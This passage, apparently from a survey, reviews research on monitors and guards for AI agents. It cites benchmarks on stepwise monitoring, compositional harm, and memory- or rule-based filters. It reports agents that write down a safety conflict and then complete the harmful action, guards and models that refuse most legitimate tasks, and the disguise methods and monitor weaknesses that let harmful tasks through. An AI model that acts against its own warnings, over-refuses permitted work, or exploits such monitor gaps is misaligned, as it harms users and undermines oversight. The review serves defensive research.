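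TACIT judges finished runs, while Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard to also check actions before they happen. StepGuard reduced the success of planted instructions on two benchmarks by 77.3%, while the agents' task performance fell by only 2.8 percentage points. But planted instructions are often harmful in themselves, so these attacks don't necessarily test combinations of harmless steps.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 runs in which a hazard develops gradually. After each turn, the monitor read the history and chose whether to stop the agent. A stop counted as perfect if it came after the first sign of danger but before the harmful action, and if the monitor named the specific kind of hazard.

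| Monitor | Perfect stops | Stopped too early | Stopped too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 31% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 32% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 44% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 64% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 61% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 16 | 28% | 47% | 0.4% |

These models are now old, but their results are still informative. They had access to the cumulative history but didn't use it well, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ had no advantage. The low rate of late stops is limited evidence of good monitoring, because every run contained a hazard and a monitor that always stopped at the first turn would never be late.

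Sun and colleagues think many monitors react to alarming words. To test this, they replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones and counted how many early stops moved to the right time. The change corrected 115 early stops for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 27 for QwQ, although both had stopped early about equally often. Sun and colleagues conclude that QwQ depends more on such words. But if QwQ still stopped early without those words, something else may have triggered the stops.

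### Carrying risk forward

A filter can also keep a running record of risk. Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, built such a system for agents that do scientific research in four stages: developing an idea, running experiments, writing a paper and reviewing it. It has two parts:

- At each stage, a language model assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "block". The system keeps the highest level so far and raises it further when certain kinds of risk occur together. Later stages therefore receive earlier warnings.
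- Before each tool call, a verifier reads the call and the full list of earlier ones. It judges whether the research request is harmful, whether the calls form a dangerous sequence, and whether this call is unsafe by itself. A combined score determines whether to allow, modify or block the call.

To test the verifier, the researchers collected 80 tasks in which an older monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. The verifier caught 63 of them (78.8%). It caught 15 of 18 in biology but only 9 of 14 in information science, possibly because its definition of a dangerous sequence was written for physical materials rather than data leaks.

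This is good evidence that checking single steps misses harm that checking the history can find. But all 80 tasks were unsafe, so they don't measure how often the verifier wrongly blocks safe tasks. The labels also depend on GPT-4o, whose safety scores agreed less well with human scores in physics and materials science than in biology and chemistry.

The verifier contributed much more to safe tool use than the running risk level did. With one of the language models tested, the older system made safe tool calls 78.1% of the time. Adding only the risk level raised this to 79.2%, adding only the verifier to 89.7%, and adding both to 92.5%. Together they made each run 37% to 44% slower.

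In the database example, if each step receives the same risk level in both sequences, keeping only the highest level gives both sequences the same final level. The verifier can tell the sequences apart because it receives the calls in order.

Swaminathan and colleagues also credit the running record for SciTrace's better resistance to other agents that try to steer the research toward harm. SciTrace rejected 65% of these attempts, compared with 39% for the older system. If the record were the main reason, the gain should be larger for gradual persuasion than for attacks made in a single message. The gains were almost the same, at 26.1 percentage points for gradual persuasion and about 25.8 for single-message attacks.

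### Joining simple elements with rules

A different approach is to use learned detectors for simple elements and a written rule for the combination. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, defined 23 elements of a language model's behavior, such as making a threat or discussing taxes. GAVEL works in four steps:

1. For each element, a language model writes about 300 short example texts.
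2. The monitored model processes these texts, and a small classifier learns to recognize each element from the model's internal activations.
3. During a conversation, the classifier records which elements have appeared so far.
4. A rule joins them with "and", "or" and "not". For instance, the rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation.

The elements come from examples, but nobody has to collect examples of every combination. An operator can write a new rule for existing elements without retraining.

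The researchers compared GAVEL with a classifier that used the same kind of activations but learned each of nine kinds of misuse directly. The tests included harmless conversations on closely related topics.

| Average over nine kinds of misuse | GAVEL | Direct classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 96% | 92% |
| False-block rate | below 1% | 7% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases allowed, so these figures imply a recall of about 92% for GAVEL and 91% for the direct classifier. The rules mainly reduced false alarms. For phishing, for example, the false-block rate fell from 35% to zero. This makes sense, because a harmless conversation may contain one element of a scam without the others.

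GAVEL did worse on some ordinary conversations, wrongly flagging 8.8% of one general collection and 0.8% of another. The same language model wrote both the training examples and the test conversations for the nine kinds of misuse. Rules can also be too broad. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model create content and that the topic be electoral politics, so an honest campaign leaflet would also match.

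Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated conversations, not sequences of tool calls, and their rules depend on which elements are present, not on their order. A rule such as "deletion and no checked backup" could still catch the harmful database sequence if the filter applied the rule at the moment of deletion. At the end of the run, the rule would not match, because all three elements would be present. None of the nine published rules uses "not", so the experiments don't test this kind of rule.

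### Facts on different screens

In *SEAM* (2026), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues tested agents on harm that can't be detected from any single screen. In one task, where nobody has bad intentions and every page is accurate, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40°C. According to Mei's client record, on another page, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

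The benchmark has 600 such scenarios, based on 150 combinations of facts. Each has a harmless version that changes one fact, such as lowering the temperature to 32°C. Another version keeps the harmful facts but adds a sentence stating the conflict to the user's instruction. The researchers used the server's records, not a language model's judgment, to determine whether an action was harmful. They also checked that the pages were harmless individually. People who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful versions and 3 of 144 from the harmless ones.

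The table gives results for the models that ran both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Harm done, facts on separate screens (no reasoning / reasoning) | Harm done, conflict stated by user (no reasoning / reasoning) | Harmless twin completed (no reasoning / reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78% / 52% | 7% / 2% | 99% / 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October build | 71% / 18% | 17% / 1% | 94% / 93% |
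| Qwen3.8-27B | 76% / 40% | 22% / 5% | 93% / 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92% / 47% | 11% / 2% | 100% / 95% |

Reasoning greatly reduced the harm, but much of it remained. The agents had almost always opened the page with the decisive fact, so the harm wasn't simply due to missing information. The hardest tasks required tracking changes, such as which version of a booking was in force.

Claude and GPT models did harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though some did so partly by doing less. Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning completed only 42% of the harmless twins. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort had the best balance, doing harm in 3.6% of runs and completing 84% of the harmless twins.

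The researchers then showed DeepSeek models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. Yet as agents, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, and they had answered "stop" when asked about 81% to 89% of those. Often they wrote down the conflict during the task and then confirmed the booking anyway. The October build did this in at least 81% of its harmful runs at its default reasoning setting.

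Without reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks but also for 38% to 44% of the harmless ones. Reasoning therefore seems to help models combine facts, which supports part of the claim that it solves composition. But an agent can reach the right conclusion by reasoning and still act against it.

As in the SameFact experiments on missing permissions, this gap is a reason to use a separate filter, but the filter still needs to be shown the right facts. When Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final confirmation and asked whether to go ahead, it answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact about the person was on the current site, but in only 2% to 14% if it had read that fact earlier in an email. The much higher rates in the other test came from showing the relevant pages together. An operator who relies on reasoning to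 catch such combinations should therefore have the system collect the relevant facts from earlier steps and give them to the filter with the proposed action.

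## Kinds of harm that no stored example covers

An operator can store examples only of harms that somebody has already seen or imagined. Whether those examples protect against new kinds of harm depends on what harmful requests have in common.

### A category held together by a purpose

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people construct to achieve a goal, now called goal-derived categories. For example, things to take from one's home during a fire include children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These share few features, and the dog is much more like other mammals than like the stereo, though most mammals don't belong to the category. People still consider some members better examples than others, as they do with birds or furniture. In later experiments, closeness to an ideal predicted which members people found typical, while resemblance to the other members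 didn't. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, although few foods reach it.

Harmful requests look a lot like a goal-derived category. Ordering a forged passport, deleting a company's only backup and mailing customer records to a stranger have little in common except the damage they do. Each is also more like some legitimate task than like the other two. If so, harmful requests don't occupy one region of the embedding space, and their average embedding doesn't represent anything in particular.

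But many harmful requests resemble one another. Phishing emails look alike, and some features, such as an attempt to avoid detection, recur across different kinds of harm. Schwarz's classifiers, trained on one set of matched pairs, also worked well on two others, though perhaps partly because of clues in the wording. Probably purpose defines the category of harmful requests as a whole, but many kinds of harm within it can be recognized by resemblance.

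A filter that relies on stored examples may miss kinds of harm that none of them covers. Suppose an operator has stored 200 harmful requests, and 30 of them are each the only example of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next harmful request belongs to an unseen kind at about 30/200, or 15%. If the filter catches 95% of requests of known kinds and 30% of requests of new kinds, it catches 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 30%, or about 85%, of all harmful requests. Catching every request of a known kind would raise this only to 89.5%. The estimate assumes that future requests come from the same source as the stored ones, so the 15% is too low if attackers are looking for new kinds of harm.

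Recall on new material can be much lower than 30%. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of seven language models to separate harmless prompts from one of two harmful collections. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench.

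In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers allowed only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o rephrased two of the prompt sets, the classifiers allowed 83% to 100%, so they had apparently learned how harmful prompts are phrased.

A new collection differs from the old one in style as well as in its kinds of harm, so the low recall doesn't isolate the effect of new harms. One of the training collections consists of forbidden questions, while AdvBench contains mostly commands, like the harmless prompts used in training. A classifier that treated questions as harmful and commands as harmless would also have low recall on AdvBench. *RSafe* (2025) presents a guard's good results on WildGuardTest as evidence that it can handle new categories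 of harm, because the guard wasn't trained on that dataset, but an unfamiliar dataset can still contain familiar harms.

### Do learning systems extend rules or compare examples?

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted a test from psychology to find out how a system treats an unseen combination of features. In their illustration, color determines an object's name and shape is irrelevant.

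| Condition | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Green diamond is a "dax", purple diamond is a "fep" | Green circle |
| Partial exposure | The same two, plus a purple circle that is a "fep" | Green circle |

In the zero-shot condition, a system should answer "dax" whether it uses a rule about color or compares examples, because the green diamond is the closest match. The extra purple circle fits the color rule, so it shouldn't change the answer of a system that uses the rule. For a system that compares examples, the green circle is now as similar to the purple circle as to the green diamond, and the system has to guess. The measure of exemplar bias is therefore

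accuracy in the zero-shot condition − accuracy in the partial-exposure condition

which is 0 for a system that uses the rule and grows as a system relies more on examples.

A filter can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that transfers are harmful if nobody approved them, whichever records they involve, and that the filter has stored one approved and one unapproved transfer of customer records. It then receives an unapproved transfer of supplier records. In the generalized context model, with equal weights on approval and type of record and a sensitivity of 3, the probability of "harmful" is 82%. If the operator adds an approved transfer of supplier records, correctly labeled harmless, the probability falls to 45%. Storing the harmful example twice to balance the labels raises it only to 62%. A rule against unapproved transfers would label the new transfer harmful in all three cases.

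Dasgupta and colleagues found a large exemplar bias in a small neural network that judged whether film reviews were positive. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film", and accuracy was 84% in the zero-shot condition but 30% with partial exposure. Image networks also leaned toward examples. One identified blond men as men 75% of the time when its training data left out blond women, but only 60% when the data included them. A correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label couldn't explain these results, because other training mixtures with the same correlation lowered accuracy much less.

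These networks were standard at the time but very different from today's language models, which can use information from the prompt as well as information stored during training in their weights, the numbers that determine how a model processes text. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data followed the rule when the examples were in their training data, but compared the new case with each example when the examples were in the prompt.

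Language models that had already trained on ordinary text behaved differently. With examples in the prompt, a model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, while one with 1 billion still relied on comparison. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many patterns that favor using rules, but that only larger models learn them. They didn't test these models on examples learned in training, so the study can't show whether large models use rules more with those examples or with examples in the prompt.

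*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared information in the prompt with fine-tuning in Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, but it tested logical inferences rather than recognition of harmful requests. The model usually did better with information in the prompt. For instance, after fine-tuning on facts that gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, it was almost always wrong when asked to identify the celebrity from the description. With the same facts in the prompt, it was nearly always right.

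The prompt helped very little with new categories. In that test, the model learned only which larger category a new one belonged to and had to infer the rest, as if it had been told only that an animal was a bird. A filter faces a similar task when its only information about a new practice is that it counts as fraud. The study gives good reason to put a policy in the prompt, but it is weak evidence that the model will recognize every new case the policy covers.

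Training on a rule's exact wording may even make a model less flexible. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether open language models that associate airplanes with speed also do so for red airplanes, but not for airplanes with broken engines. Larger models were better at extending the association, but models of every size had trouble adjusting it to the context. Bare statements such as "airplanes are fast" in the training data were associated with less flexible use of the knowledge. They confirmed the effect by training a 68-million-parameter model on invented categories, where mixing statements, instances, exceptions and explanations worked better than repetition. That model is tiny, so the result is only suggestive for guards trained on policy text.

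### When nothing stored is close

A nearest-neighbor classifier always finds neighbors, however distant they are. Suppose an agent receives a request to silence the alarm on a hospital's drug refrigerator, and the three closest stored requests are two harmless ones at cosine distances of 0.70 and 0.72 and a harmful one at 0.75. Weighting each by 1/distance gives a harm score of 0.32, so at a threshold of 0.5 the filter allows the request. The score would be the same if all three distances were ten times smaller, so it doesn't indicate whether any stored request is relevant.

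The operator can set a distance cutoff, such as 0.5, and treat any request whose nearest neighbor is farther away as unfamiliar. The filter can then allow unfamiliar requests, block them, or pass them to a person or a policy classifier. The figures below are invented and based on 300 unfamiliar requests a day, 6 of them harmful, and a reviewer who catches 5 of the 6 and wrongly blocks 5% of the others.

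| Choice | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests blocked | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 294 | 0 |
| Pass on | 1 | 15 | 300 |

Blocking is better than allowing only if allowing one harmful request does more damage than wrongly blocking 49 harmless ones. Sending requests for review avoids most of the damage from both kinds of error but takes time and money. An operator could limit review to actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments, and let the agent draft an unfamiliar document without delay.

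### Storing only harmless requests

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, take the second option as far as it goes. Their filter, T3, stores about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones, and flags whatever looks unusual. It works in three steps:

1. Three encoders each convert the prompt into an embedding.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four numbers that describe how the prompt lies among the stored ones. To do this, it draws a ball around every stored prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest stored neighbors. Two of the numbers record whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many balls it falls inside. The other two use a ball around the new prompt and record whether it contains any stored prompts and what share of them.
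3. A statistical model, fitted only to harmless prompts, judges how unusual the resulting twelve numbers are.

The ball around the new prompt extends to its nearest neighbors among the other prompts being tested, so the prompt's score can depend on which prompts the filter processes with it.

The table shows results for one of the two versions of T3. The last column gives the false-block rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful cases.

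| Harmful cases | AUROC | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of human-resources policies | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 2% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 59% |
| BeaverTails (harmful chat prompts) | 0.608 | 88% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 88% |

T3 did best on text that looks least like ordinary instructions to a chatbot. As in the Reflex-Guard tests, the harmful and harmless cases came from different collections, so a filter that flagged every tweet would have scored just as well on OffensEval. Ganguly and colleagues also overstate T3's advantage over other filters. They report 37 times fewer false alarms on OffensEval than the best alternative, whose false alarm rate they give as 75.2%, but their own results include a commercial filter with a rate of 51.7%. T3's rate is about 26 times lower than that filter's.

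T3's main weakness is that it flags harmless requests when they are unfamiliar. If a company starts using its agent to calculate customs duties, every request on the first day may be unlike any stored example, and T3 will tend to flag such requests until the operator adds harmless examples of that work. T3 performed well on most test sets with just 500 harmless examples. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it wrongly blocked 22% to 25% of prompts, compared with 15% for a version of Llama Guard.

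The opposite problem is harm that looks familiar. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on pairs of chatbot answers, storing the answer people preferred in each pair as safe. T3 and every other method they tried performed close to chance because the two answers in a pair were nearly identical. T3 did much better on harmful requests disguised as study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, though the disguise may have given these requests a recognizable style. An unapproved transfer of customer records would not look unusual if it were worded like the approved ones. Like the dog in the burning house, the transfer belongs to its category because of its consequences, but otherwise resembles things outside that category.

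### What a written rule reaches

A rule can cover a case that nobody has seen before. Suppose a user asks an agent to hide customer records in the pixels of a picture and post the picture on the company's public website. The filter may have no similar example stored, but a rule against sending customer records outside the company without approval forbids it. The policy classifier still has to recognize that posting the picture would disclose the records.

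The same rule has gaps. It doesn't cover an agent that falsifies customer records inside the company, because no records leave. A classifier that follows the policy exactly will allow such harm. The rule also has vague terms. A contractor with a company email address might or might not count as "outside", and an average based on three customers might or might not count as a "customer record". The classifier has to interpret these terms, and may interpret them differently for similar requests.

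Operators can close gaps with a broad clause, such as a ban on any other action that could seriously harm customers. *GSPR* (2025) did something similar in training by adding a category called "others" to some examples so that its guard would also consider risks outside the list. A broad clause covers more cases but is vaguer, and a classifier may then judge a request by how much it resembles familiar harms.

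Rules extracted from past cases can miss requirements in the original policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives an example about publishing reports. The full rule might permit only an aggregate summary without personal identifiers, while a rule extracted from training cases might require only that certain restricted fields be redacted. A list of individual customers with those fields redacted would satisfy the extracted rule but violate the full one.

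### A new example or a new clause

An operator can quickly add an example of a new kind of harm to a nearest-neighbor filter, with almost no extra computation per request, but the example protects only against requests close to it. The operator may need to add several wordings of the harmful request, along with similar harmless requests to limit false alarms. Even a correct example can make another verdict worse, as the transfer of supplier records shows.

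A new clause can cover every wording of a request, and a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can apply it without retraining. But the clause may conflict with existing exceptions, so the operator should rerun old cases before using it. The classifier also has to process the clause with each request, so 60 extra tokens become 60 million a day for a filter that handles a million daily requests. Longer policies are harder to apply correctly, too.

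### Tests on unfamiliar policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models apply policies they have never seen. The benchmark pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model must list every rule that the conversation violates. The hardest policies use entirely fictional concepts, so knowing common kinds of harm does not help. The table shows how often models listed exactly the right rules.

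| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54% | 39% | 47% |
| Added exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35% | 2% | 42% |
| Fictional concepts | 33 | 13% | 0.2% | 8% |

Exact match is a strict standard, like OpenAI's multi-policy accuracy. Based on the benchmark's other error figures, GPT-5.5 seems to have misjudged about 4% of the rules, both when they were independent and when they had exceptions. Its drop from 54% to 35% may therefore come mostly from having more rules to judge. With fictional concepts, it misjudged roughly 6% to 9%. A filter that only has to block or allow a conversation could tolerate some of these mistakes, since the conversations violated about six rules on average.

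gpt-oss-safeguard had much more trouble with whole policies. It improved greatly when it judged one rule at a time, although the benchmark then also organized the relevant parts of the policy for it. This method requires a separate judgment for each rule, so it would be expensive for an agent that takes many steps.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most on the unfamiliar policies. On a more lenient score, the highest reasoning effort scored 14.5 points above low effort on policies with fictional concepts and 5.5 points above it on those with exceptions, but made little difference on those with independent rules. Many of the remaining errors occurred because models relied on superficial resemblance. They matched keywords in the conversation to a rule without checking whether the chatbot had endorsed a statement or only quoted it, and they applied exceptions because one phrase seemed relevant.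 The benchmark leaves out much of the difficulty of vague rules, because human reviewers removed the ambiguous cases they found.

Guards trained to follow policies can still depend on the policies they trained with. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained a 7-billion-parameter image guard on pairs in which the same picture was acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. Its accuracy was 86% on the families of policies used in training and 70% on held-out policies. People scored 88% and 90% respectively, so the held-out policies weren't harder for them. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 70% on the training families but outperformed the guard on the held-out policies, with 78%.

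Written reasoning may help most when a new policy contradicts what a guard learned in training. *Safety Through Reasoning* compared guards with and without reasoning on two test sets of custom policies. One set included policies that allowed content a guard's usual categories would forbid, such as slurs in a game and graphic descriptions in legal work. On that set, the guard with reasoning had an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the guard without it. On the other set, which had more conventional restrictions such as a ban on tax advice, the scores were 0.88 with reasoning and 0.87 without it.

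## Classifiers that combine stored cases with rules

A filter can use both strategies, applying a rule and, where the rule is vague or has exceptions, comparing the request to past cases. Psychologists built models of this kind in the 1990s, and lawyers have long worked this way.

### A rule module and an exemplar module

Michael Erickson and John Kruschke published the model ATRIUM in 1998. It contains two modules that judge every case in parallel. One applies a rule about a single feature, and the other is ALCOVE, the exemplar model that learns its attention weights from errors. A third part, the gate, determines how much each module counts:

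P(harmful) = g · P(exemplar module) + (1 − g) · P(rule module)

For each new case, the gate computes g, a value between 0 and 1, from the case's similarity to stored cases. It learns from feedback which module does better on each kind of case.

Suppose a company's filter has a rule module that treats unapproved transfers of customer records as harmful. The company makes one exception, for a weekly report that it must by law send to a regulator. After training, g is 0.9 for requests close to the regulator's report and 0.1 for all others. When the next weekly report arrives, the rule module gives a probability of 0.95 and the exemplar module 0.05, so the combined probability is 0.14 and the filter allows the transfer. An unapproved transfer to a newspaper also gets 0.95 from the rule module. The exemplar module gives it only 0.40, because the most similar stored case is the regulator's report.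 But g is 0.1 for this request, so the combined probability is about 0.90 and the filter blocks the transfer.

Erickson and Kruschke taught people to sort rectangles by a rule about one feature, with a few exceptions. People later applied the rule even to new rectangles that looked most like one of the exceptions. ATRIUM reproduced this behavior, while ALCOVE alone applied the exceptions to too many new rectangles. Other researchers then modified the exemplar model to fit the result. In 2008, Stephen Denton, Kruschke and Erickson reported a new experiment that the modified model could not explain but a hybrid could.

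Allen and Brooks found that old examples interfered with people's use of a rule they already knew, but a well-trained gate may be better at ignoring irrelevant examples.

### Statutes and precedents

Statutes often use vague terms, so courts also look at how earlier courts applied them. US tax law, for example, let people deduct the cost of a home office that they used regularly and exclusively as their principal place of business, but for many years it didn't define "principal place". In 1991 Edwina Rissland and David Skalak described CABARET, a program that reasoned about this deduction using both the statute and past cases. If a taxpayer met every condition except one, CABARET looked for a past case in which a similar taxpayer had failed the same condition and still won. If the taxpayer met all the conditions, it could look for a case that a similar taxpayer had lost anyway, to support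 the other side.

A court also explains which facts decided a case, so a lawyer can argue that the precedent doesn't apply because one of those facts is different. Similarity helps lawyers find relevant precedents, but the court's reasons determine whether they apply.

A filter could use past decisions in the same way. Suppose reviewers once decided that a contractor with a company email address was still "outside the company" because the contractor also worked for a competitor. The filter could apply this decision to another contractor with the same conflict, but the reviewers' reason would not cover a contractor who works only for the company.

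### Retrieved cases as evidence

Language models can compare a request with past cases without a programmer defining the relevant facts in advance. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) at Meta built an early filter of this kind. It stored 7,050 prompts, each with a label and an explanation. For every new prompt, it retrieved the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones, and a fine-tuned language model used all four to classify the prompt. A pure nearest-neighbor system such as kNNGuard counts the labels of the closest examples. In Class-RAG that count would always be a tie, so the model has to use the content of the examples.

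The filter could adapt to new material without retraining. On prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, its average precision across all levels of recall was 0.229, where 1 is perfect. After Chen and colleagues added 1,691 examples from that dataset and one other, the score rose to 0.791. However, all the harmless prompts in the unfamiliar dataset were photo captions, and the harmful ones came from another source, so the new examples may have taught the filter to recognize captions more than to recognize harm.

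Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, applied the idea to records of what agents did. Their system judges finished runs in three steps:

1. A language model tags each record in a collection with its setting, the type of risk and the agent's behavior.
2. The system groups similar records and stores the most central one from each group, about a tenth of the collection. For each stored record, the language model receives the correct label and writes out reasoning that leads to it.
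3. For a new record, the system finds the eight stored records with the most similar content and keeps the three whose tags match best. The language model reads these three, with their reasoning, and then judges the new record.

Luo and colleagues used R-Judge, a set of agent records with human labels, to test what each part contributes. They ran the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model that is now old.

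| What the model received with the record | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 77.8% |
| Three closest cases, without reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three random cases, with reasoning | 82.8% |
| All stored cases, with reasoning | 72.0% |
| Three closest cases, with reasoning | 96.1% |

Stored cases helped very little unless they were both similar to the record being judged and accompanied by reasons. The full system was about as accurate as individual human annotators, who averaged 95.7%. The stored cases came from the same benchmark as the test records, so the gain will probably be smaller for an operator whose agents do less familiar work.

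Stored cases can also convey a standard that nobody has written down. Luo and colleagues made two versions of a set of 1,476 agent records, labeling the ambiguous records strictly in one and leniently in the other. Without stored cases, Gemini's judgments matched 68% of the strict labels and 83% of the lenient ones. With stored cases from the version being tested, they matched 91% of the labels in both.

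A later benchmark, *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), combines such cases with written criteria. It measures whether pressure from supervisors, other agents or misleading memories makes an agent behave badly. It has separate judges for unauthorized disclosure, destructive operations and poor work, with collections of 241, 238 and 477 cases respectively. Each judge receives a written definition of its offense and the three most similar cases from its collection. Human experts wrote the labels and reasons for these cases.

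The judges agreed with human labels on 98%, 97.5% and 95% of 200 test runs each. Luo and colleagues kept the test runs out of the collections, but the stored cases could still include runs of the same tasks under different pressure, which may have made the test easier. The published comparison also uses the same stored cases for every language model, so it doesn't show how much the cases added to the definitions.

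### When to block and when to allow

A memory that contains only harmful cases has an obvious weakness. The more cases it holds, the more harmless requests resemble one of them. In *MEMBRANE* (2026), Choi, Yang and colleagues address this by storing what they call cells. Each cell pairs the conditions for blocking a type of request with the conditions for allowing a similar one. A cell for the customer-records example might look like this:

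| Part of the cell | Content |
|---|---|
| Requested action | Send customer records to an outside address |
| Harm | Disclosure of personal data |
| Block if | The recipient is outside the company and the data owner has not approved the transfer |
| Allow if | The data owner has approved this transfer to this recipient |

A real cell also records the strategy a harmful request uses to get past the guard. Cells describe actions in general terms, so one cell can apply to several tools that do the same thing.

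MEMBRANE judges a request in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the request into an embedding, and the system retrieves the cells with the most similar embeddings. It deliberately retrieves more than it needs. The similarity score is 1 − D/2, where D is the cosine distance, so a distance of 0.3 gives a score of 0.85.
2. A language model checks whether each cell applies, might apply or doesn't apply to the request, and the system discards the cells that don't apply.
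3. A language model reads the request with the remaining cells and decides whether it is safe.

The relevance check filters out retrieved cells that resemble a request but don't apply to it. For example, a request to summarize customer complaints might retrieve the cell above because both involve customer records. The check should discard that cell because the summary stays inside the company.

The system learns from pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Depending on how the guard judged the pair, a language model creates, revises or deletes a cell, or leaves the memory unchanged. A mechanical check rejects duplicates and badly formed cells. At run time, the cells thus give the guard the kind of contrast that Schwarz's classifiers learned by training on matched pairs.

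After MEMBRANE had learned from 32 pairs, Choi and colleagues tested it on 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks from AgentHarm. They repeated the test with six methods of disguising the harmful tasks. The ranges in the table cover all six.

| Guard | Type | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMBRANE | Memory | 7–14% | 1–53% |
| AGrail | Memory | 28–32% | 27–56% |
| GuardAgent | Memory | 52–53% | 9–36% |
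| ShieldAgent | Fixed policy | 52–54% | 11–35% |
| TrustAgent | Fixed policy | 73–85% | 0–15% |

MEMBRANE allowed fewer harmful tasks and refused fewer harmless ones than AGrail with every method. It refused far fewer harmless tasks than the other three guards but often allowed more harmful ones. With the method that worked best against it, MEMBRANE allowed 53% of harmful tasks, while TrustAgent allowed 6% but refused 85% of harmless ones. Few operators could use a guard that refuses most legitimate work, but MEMBRANE needs other safeguards to catch the harmful tasks it allows.

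### What each part contributes

Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) independently arrived at a similar design in *SafeHarbor*. Their system groups stored harmful tasks and gives each group a prohibition and an exemption. A language model writes the exemption after reading similar harmless tasks. Both teams removed parts of their systems one at a time and tested what remained on AgentHarm.

| System | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
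|---|---|---|
| MEMBRANE | 74.1% | 6.3% |
| – without conditions for blocking and allowing | 80.6% | 20.5% |
| – without learning from pairs | 71.7% | 26.2% |
| – without the relevance check | 71.1% | 8.8% |
| SafeHarbor | 89.2% | 9.1% |
| – without exemptions | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| – without a language model's judgment | 67.6% | 6.4% |

The two systems' scores aren't comparable, because the MEMBRANE figures average over disguised and undisguised tasks. In both systems, though, exemptions greatly reduce wrongful refusals and slightly increase the number of harmful tasks that get through. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. At the rates for MEMBRANE, including the conditions in the cells would prevent about 139 wrongful refusals and let through one more harmful request. Learning from pairs doesn't involve this tradeoff, since removing it made both rates worse.

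Similarity alone is not enough for SafeHarbor either. Without a language model to decide whether the prohibition or the exemption applies, it missed almost a third of the harmful tasks (last row of the table). SafeHarbor can skip the language model's decision when a request has a low harm score and lies close to a stored harmless request. With this shortcut, it took 0.31 seconds per request on average. MEMBRANE takes about 2.4 seconds, even without its relevance check.

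SafeHarbor's results also depend on the agent it protects. The figures above are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With GPT-4o, SafeHarbor still refused 25% of harmless tasks, compared with 50% for GPT-4o without a guard.

Another approach is to use memory only for what the rules can't handle. The system in *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises its rules after an agent makes a mistake. If the same type of mistake persists after repeated revisions, the system stores the lesson from those cases in a separate memory. This resembles RULEX, in which a learner keeps a simple rule and memorizes the exceptions.

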